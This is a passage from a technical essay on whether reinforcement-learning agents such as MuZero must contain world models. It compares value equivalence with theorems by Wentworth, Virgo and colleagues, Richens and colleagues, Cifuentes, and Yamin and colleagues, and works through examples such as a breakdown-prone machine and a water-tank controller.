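MuZero doesn't face Wentworth's problem when it plays. It keeps its recent screens or board positions in full until it chooses a move, and each trained agent plays one game with one reward, so no later message changes its task.

A similar problem arises inside the network. The representation function h compresses the agent's history into a latent state before the search chooses which action sequences to examine. We could treat the latent state as the note, the action sequence as the later input, and the predicted rewards and values as the response. A network that predicts perfectly must give two histories different latent states if their expected rewards differ for some action sequence. It can merge them if their expected rewards and values are the same for every sequence, as value equivalence allows.

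The blurred camera image shows how this differs from what a policy needs. The table lists the minimum each agent would have to keep from the image to make no mistakes.

| Agent | Information kept from the image |
|---|---|
| model-free policy | whether the chance p that the machine works is above 0.2 |
| value-equivalent model | p itself, since running the machine earns 4p on average |
| model of everything in the picture | p and the time on the clock |

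Under this reading, the model-free policy keeps a correct decision but not the posterior. The value-equivalent model keeps the part of the posterior that affects reward. Neither satisfies the theorem for the whole scene, because predicting rewards doesn't involve enough different tasks.

MuZero falls short of the conditions in two other ways. He and colleagues found errors in its predictions even on the agent's own policy, so we can't conclude that its latent states make all the distinctions they should. Its training doesn't penalize storing information, apart from a penalty on large weights, so the latent states may include the clock after all. *What Capable Agents Must Know* follows Wentworth's approach but assumes low average regret, meaning a small average shortfall from the best possible performance, instead of optimal decisions.

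The theorem might also apply to what MuZero's weights store. In comments on Wentworth's post, readers suggested treating a network's training data as the earlier input, its weights as the memory and each new example as the later input. Wentworth broadly agreed and expected the theorem to apply to most architectures, but said each would need a careful setup. One reader added that real training data won't make every feature of the world relevant, so a network would store what had mattered to its performance so far.

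For MuZero, the new examples would be positions it hasn't seen. Go positions are hugely varied, so the weights may need to store a great deal about how the game works, even though the reward never changes. This is only a suggestion, since nobody in that discussion worked out the details for MuZero or any other network.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Artificial life researchers have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Starting from this observation, Virgo and colleagues change what it means to have a model, rather than adding conditions until one becomes necessary.

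They describe the agent and its environment as two machines that interact in steps. At each step the agent acts according to its internal state, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success, and these form the good set. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that once the agent and environment are in it, they never leave. This definition doesn't involve entropy, optimality or simplicity, and the agent doesn't need to see the whole environment.

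Suppose a water tank is empty at level 0, overflows at level 5, and is in good condition at levels 1 to 4. Its controller has two states, "fill" and "drain", which raise or lower the water by one level at each step. The controller switches to draining when one sensor signals that the water has reached level 4, and to filling when another signals that it has reached level 1.

The tank will always stay in good condition if the controller is filling and the level is 1, 2 or 3, or if it is draining and the level is 2, 3 or 4. These six combinations form a closed set. An observer can use them to attribute beliefs to the controller, which "believes" that the level is 1, 2 or 3 when it is filling and 2, 3 or 4 when it is draining.

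The beliefs also have to change as a reasonable person's would. Suppose the upper sensor signals while the controller is filling. Someone who knew that the level had been 1, 2 or 3 could work out that it is now 4. The controller switches to draining, which corresponds to the belief that the level is 2, 3 or 4. This belief is less precise than it could be, but it is still true, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information in this way.

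They prove that an agent keeps itself and its environment in a closed part of the good set if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs that are updated consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The model behind these beliefs can be the environment itself, with all its rules. For the tank, the observer supplies the rules for how the water level changes, and the controller stores only whether it is filling or draining.

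Virgo and colleagues emphasise that such a model can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, but it keeps a door open. Their theorem lets an observer attribute to the doorstop a permanent belief that the door is in one of the states it will stay in. A detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on what happens, so the attributed model reflects real knowledge. Many agents lie between the two. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator should start with building a model.

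### MuZero's attributed model

MuZero could satisfy this version, with some adjustments. The theorem covers only deterministic systems, which excludes the machine that breaks half the time, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending the proof to probabilities isn't obvious. We would therefore have to fix MuZero's random choices in advance and have it play against a predictable opponent. An observer could then count every Go position that MuZero hasn't lost as good, and use the games it wins as the closed set.

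This condition is very easy to meet. If a weak program wins one game against this opponent, the positions in that game form a closed set, because the game stays in its final position once it ends. The program is then a good regulator for that set, even if it loses from every other starting position.

The beliefs that the observer attributes to MuZero would also not belong to its latent states. MuZero computes a new latent state from its stored history for each move instead of carrying the old one over, so the internal state that the theorem refers to is the history. The theorem depends only on which action follows which history, so it would also apply to MuZero without its dynamics function, with the policy prior choosing the moves, and to a model-free program that won the same games. In each case the observer could attribute a complete model of Go to the program, including details that a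 value-equivalent model would omit.

The theorem therefore doesn't show whether anything inside the agent corresponds to the model the observer describes. The observer could also choose a simpler model, or one of a different environment, as long as the beliefs remain consistent. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a numerical measure might show which interpretations are better, but they don't propose one. Without such a measure, their theorem gives us no reason to prefer the complete model of Go to a value-equivalent one when we describe MuZero.

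## Must an agent with many goals have more than a value-equivalent model?

An observer who attributes beliefs to MuZero can choose either a complete model of Go or a value-equivalent one. Richens and colleagues proved that the observer has no such freedom when an agent can pursue many different goals and does nearly as well as possible on each, because we can then recover the environment's real transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The recovered model is complete, so it includes details that a value-equivalent model may leave out, such as the clock on the wall.

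### Agents that can pursue many goals

The theorem's environment is a Markov decision process without a reward or a discount factor. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. It must be possible to get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The agent observes the full state. The machine from earlier sections qualifies, since running it can break it and repairing it always fixes it.

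Goals take the place of rewards. The simplest goal is to bring about one of a chosen set of states or actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these simple goals, called sub-goals, which the agent must complete in order. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. Depth doesn't depend on how long the goal takes, so "eventually win this game of Go" has depth 1 even if the game lasts 200 moves.

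A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot should look for the engineer.

The agent receives a goal along with the history so far, and always responds to the same input with the same action. Its failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

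probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible probability of success

If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent was trained or whether it has a model.

### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose we want to know how likely a working machine is to break when the agent runs it, but we can only watch what the agent does. We give it a goal with two alternatives, both of which involve running the working machine 10 times and repairing it after each breakdown:

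- begin by running the machine, and finish with at most k breakdowns
- begin by repairing the machine, and finish with more than k breakdowns.

The opening action only shows which alternative the agent has chosen. After that, the agent can't affect how often the machine breaks, and it has unlimited time to complete the 10 runs. Its chance of success therefore depends only on k and on the machine. If the machine breaks half the time, the chances are:

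| k | At most k breakdowns | More than k breakdowns | Better opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | repair |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.62 | repair |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | run |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | run |

As we raise k, a perfect agent switches from repairing to running at k = 5, which gives an estimate of 5/10, or 0.5. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the worse alternative only if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The agent could therefore choose wrongly at k = 4 or 5, but not at 3 or 6, so it must switch at 4, 5 or 6, and our estimate will be between 0.4 and 0.6.

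Each run adds two sub-goals, one for running the working machine and one for what happens next, and the opening action adds one more, so ten runs make a goal of depth 21. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition rule. The procedure is the same for every agent and environment that meet the conditions, and the only information it uses from the agent is its choices.

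### How accurate the recovered model is

For an agent that handles all goals up to depth n, the error in each estimated probability p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a machine that breaks half the time, the bound gives:

| Goal depth | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
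| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 may be only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best agent. But if it still meets that standard at depth 1,001, its choices give an estimate of the probability about as precise as one from a much better agent at depth 101. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model to meet such a standard on long sequences of goals.

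The bound is weakest for rare events, relative to their probability. If a transition has probability 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 1,001 could have an error of 0.0015, so it may treat the transition as impossible. A value-equivalent model couldn't ignore the transition if its outcome were worth 10,000, because that would lower the expected value by 10. At any finite depth, then, an agent with many goals may model rare events less accurately than value equivalence requires.

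At depth 1, the bound divides by zero, so it doesn't limit the error. To check whether this was only a weakness of their proof, Richens and colleagues considered a myopic agent, which pursues only goals it must achieve at the next step. They proved that even a perfect myopic agent reveals nothing about any transition probability.

In the machine example, repairing is always a best choice if the goal is a working machine at the next step, and running a working machine is always a best choice if the goal is a faulty one. This holds whatever the chance of a breakdown, so a myopic agent can choose perfectly without knowing that chance.

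### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random play. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
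|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's bound guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked, because the agents did well on average. This suggests the result may extend to agents that do well on most goals but not all.

All the agents were model-based, so the experiment doesn't show that agents without a model end up acquiring one. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its data and planned with those estimates. An agent with 10,000 steps would have tried each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives a typical error of about 0.03, close to the lowest errors in the table. The procedure therefore probably recovered the model the researchers built into the agent, including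 the model's mistakes.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they can't fully see.

We learn less from the choices of an agent that randomises. If it tosses a coin to choose between the two alternatives, whatever k is, it always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and we learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore assumes that δ is below 0.5. We then look for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to start by running than by repairing. The resulting bound is looser. For 50 runs of the machine and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

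More surprisingly, the result extends to hidden states. Suppose the operator can't see the machine and presses the two buttons at random. The operator will eventually have run a working machine 10 times, and the number of breakdowns will follow the same probabilities as before. The operator still has to choose the right first action, which requires knowing how often the machine breaks. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it.

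This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the machine's true condition. If the goals concerned only what the operator could observe, an operator who always saw the same thing would not need to know how often the machine breaks. Cifuentes also warns that the result may fail if the agent loses something by taking longer, since random button-pressing would no longer be optimal.

Cifuentes also used fewer and simpler goals. Written out in full, the goal with 10 runs lists all 1,024 possible orders of breakdowns and successes. Cifuentes's goals have only two sequences, such as a breakdown on the next run or s runs without one. If the machine breaks one time in five, a breakdown on the next run has a chance of 0.2, compared with 0.21 for seven good runs and 0.17 for eight. A perfect agent therefore aims for s good runs up to s = 7 and for the breakdown from s = 8. From that switch, we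 can infer that the chance of a breakdown is between 0.188 and 0.203. For imperfect agents that don't randomise, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the original general bound, as long as δ is below 0.5.

### Does the agent really contain the model?

A sceptic could accept all these proofs and still doubt that the agent contains a model. Suppose the operator has a table whose rows list "repair" for each k from 0 to 4 and "run" for each k from 5 to 10. We can work out from the table that the machine breaks about half the time, but no row contains that number, and the operator never uses the table to predict a breakdown.

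Richens and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. But they distinguish their result from older theorems that fit a world model and a set of preferences to an agent's behaviour, which can sometimes assign a model even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem recovers the environment's real probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in that environment.

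They also argue that any model encoded in the policy must be encoded in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while running, because the policy is a function of those activations. They add that a probe can leave it unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe, because researchers train the probe on labelled examples. Their procedure involves no training.

But the argument about activations doesn't show that we could read the probabilities from a latent state. When the network receives one goal, its activations only have to determine one action, which shows which side of a threshold the probability is on. We get the probability by comparing choices across many goals. In an environment with fixed rules, the chance of a breakdown is also the same in every episode, so the network could store the effects of that chance in its weights. The latent state would only have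 to record the current state of the environment. A frozen probe couldn't test whether the latent state encodes the chance of a breakdown, because that chance wouldn't vary.

Another objection is that the theorem assumes almost everything it proves. Its goals are effectively bets on how often the machine breaks, so it isn't surprising that an agent that always bets well reveals the odds. A maintenance robot might be excellent at repairing machines and finding engineers but poor at judging whether a machine will break more than five times in ten. Such a robot would be general in the ordinary sense without meeting the theorem's conditions.

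Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient, and their experiments suggest that an agent doesn't have to be good at every goal. They conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. That conclusion holds for agents that meet the conditions, but nobody has shown that an agent must meet them to do ordinary useful tasks.

### What the agent must remember

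The argument about weights assumes that the rules are fixed. If the rules vary between episodes and the agent must work out which ones apply, it can't rely on the weights alone. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* Their agent faces several versions of an environment, called domains, without being told which one it is in. It chooses its actions based on the goal and a memory, which is some summary of its history.

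Their first theorem concerns two domains that require different actions in the same state. If the agent is nearly optimal in both, its memory must differ between the domains when it reaches that state. The required difference depends on how far the agent falls short of optimal, how likely it is to reach the state, how much value the wrong action loses, and the discount. Suppose the agent falls short by 0.05 in each domain, always reaches the state, and would lose 0.5 by choosing the wrong action there, with a discount of 0.8 by that point. The two distributions of memories must then be at least 0.75 apart on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

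This theorem doesn't require the agent to distinguish domains that call for the same actions. If the clock runs fast in one domain and slow in another, an agent that never needs the clock can have the same memories in both. So far, the theorem allows the same freedom as value equivalence.

The second theorem requires more of the memory, which must contain enough information to estimate the values of a set of probe goals that each depend only on the next state. For example, if a probe goal gives a reward of 1 when the machine is faulty at the next step, the value of running the machine equals the chance of a breakdown. Yamin and colleagues prove that some decoder could then reconstruct the transition probabilities from the memory. The reconstruction error is at most twice the sum of two errors, one in the value estimates and one from how incompletely the probe goals cover the relevant distinctions.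 The reconstruction captures only the distinctions that the probe goals test.

If an agent estimates values accurately, one-step goals are enough to reveal what it knows about its environment, although they reveal nothing about Richens and colleagues' myopic agent, which only chooses actions. A choice shows only which action is better, whereas a value also shows how good it is. Estimating values accurately therefore requires knowing more about the environment than choosing well does, unless the choosing agent has deep goals.

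Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends at a fork. The agent must reach either the upper or the lower exit, and in half the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. All the agents learned by Q-learning, without an explicit model. After training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the agents' internal states to identify the domain, and a small decoder to predict the next state at the fork.

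| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy on return visits to the fork | Decoder error (error when always guessing the commonest outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no memory | 19% | 50% | 0.28 (0.28) |
| sees the last three steps | 88% | 97% | 0.33 (0.47) |
| recurrent, remembers states | 75% | 97% | 0.17 (0.46) |
| recurrent, remembers states and actions | 78% | 100% | 0.28 (0.48) |
| no memory, but told the domain | 100% | not reported | 0.00 (0.50) |

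The agents with memory tried one direction, saw where it led, and stored what they had learned. But the right action in ForkWorld depends on the domain, so any good agent would have to record the domain. The experiment doesn't show whether agents also record details that don't matter to their goals.

The ForkWorld experiment also isn't a strict test of the first theorem. On the first visit to the fork, the probe did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor reveals the domain. Under the theorem, an agent close enough to optimal would already have different memories in different domains by then, so no agent in ForkWorld can be that close. The return visits show how an agent's memory comes to separate the domains, but the theorem doesn't apply to these agents.

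An agent can also need to know more to handle changes to its environment than to handle changes to its goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that does well under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues explain that if a machine's warning light and its noise always occur together, the transition probabilities don't show which causes the other. An agent needs to know this if it must cope when someone disconnects the light, but not if it only pursues many goals in one environment.

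### Many rewards leave only one model

Value equivalence concerns rewards rather than goals, but it leads to a similar result. The derivation below uses standard definitions and is not taken from a paper.

Suppose the model and the environment share a finite set of S states. Choose a policy, and let P be the matrix that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under that policy. Let r be the list of rewards that the policy expects in each state. The policy's value function v satisfies

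v = r + γPv, so v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. Now suppose the model has its own matrix P̃ and gives this policy the right values for every reward function that we supply:

(I − γP̃)⁻¹ r = (I − γP)⁻¹ r, for every r

If the reward is 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else, each side of the equation is one column of the inverse matrix on that side. Repeating this for each state shows that the two inverses are equal, so I − γP̃ = I − γP. If γ > 0, then P̃ = P.

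For a policy that always takes the same action a, P contains the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a). Knowing P for one such policy per action therefore determines the entire transition rule. S − 1 reward functions are enough, provided that none is a weighted sum of the others and a constant, because a constant reward has the same value in every model.

The machine has two states, so one reward function is enough. Suppose the operator always runs the machine, γ is 0.5, and each step that starts with a working machine gives a reward of 1. The working state then has a value of 1.33 and the faulty state a value of 0. If x is the model's probability that a working machine keeps working, then 1.33 = 1 + 0.5 × x × 1.33, so x = 0.5.

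This derivation assumes that the model uses the right rewards. The definition in *Proper Value Equivalence* lets the model have its own rewards, and wrong rewards can hide errors in the transitions. The motionless model of the two-state ring gave the right values of 4 and 2 only because it replaced the true rewards of 3 and 0 with 2 and 1. With the true rewards, it would give values of 6 and 0. MuZero's reward loss limits this kind of compensation.

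A single reward function gives far fewer equations. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 free transition probabilities, but the values of the four constant policies under one known reward function give at most 400 equations. Other policies add more, enough to determine the true model for the machine without a clock. But they can't determine a feature that doesn't affect any of the values.

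Suppose each step takes a minute, and the model's clock jumps to an even minute after the first step and stays there. This model is properly value equivalent (PVE) for all policies that ignore the clock. Suppose a second reward function then gives a reward of 1 at each even minute. The true values are 1.33 from an even minute and 0.67 from an odd one, but the model's values are 2 and 1. Adding this reward function therefore rules the model out, but it doesn't require a model to track the hour.

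### Why MuZero falls outside these theorems

MuZero has no input for a goal. Each trained agent plays one game for one reward, so we can't change the goal and see whether its moves change. In Go, its only goal is to win. That goal has depth 1, and the bound at that depth is trivial. The proof about myopic agents doesn't cover this goal either, since winning takes many moves.

The environments don't fit the theorem's assumptions well either. The theorem requires a route from every state to every other, but MuZero's training treats a finished game as a state that never changes. In a board game, the opponent is part of the environment, and its play changes during training because MuZero plays against itself. Atari screens can hide part of the state, though Cifuentes' extension might cover that if the goals referred to the game's true state.

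So MuZero could play Go perfectly with a model that is value equivalent for winning and wrong about everything else, without contradicting any of these theorems. The theorems also don't show that MuZero's model is incomplete.

A MuZero that could pursue many goals would come closer to the theorem's conditions, but training on several tasks wouldn't be enough. The agent would have to take the goal as an input and achieve some fixed fraction of the best success rate on goals that test every transition, including transitions that no designer cares about. Anand and colleagues' robot-arm agents fell far short of this, at first failing most of the time on new tasks. Their simulated arm also has a continuous range of positions, while the proofs assume a finite number of states.

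An agent with an intermediate number of goals needs a model that is accurate about every difference that matters to its goals. For example, a robot arm can ignore the clock if its tasks depend only on the positions of the arm and the objects. It has to model the clock only if one of its goals depends on it. Wentworth's theorem about storing information before the task is known has a similar condition.

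If every state had its own goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state, the average reward the model should predict after one step would be the probability of reaching the state. MuZero's reward loss would then train the model to predict the full distribution of next states without reconstructing observations. The model would be value equivalent for every reward function and would also be a full model.
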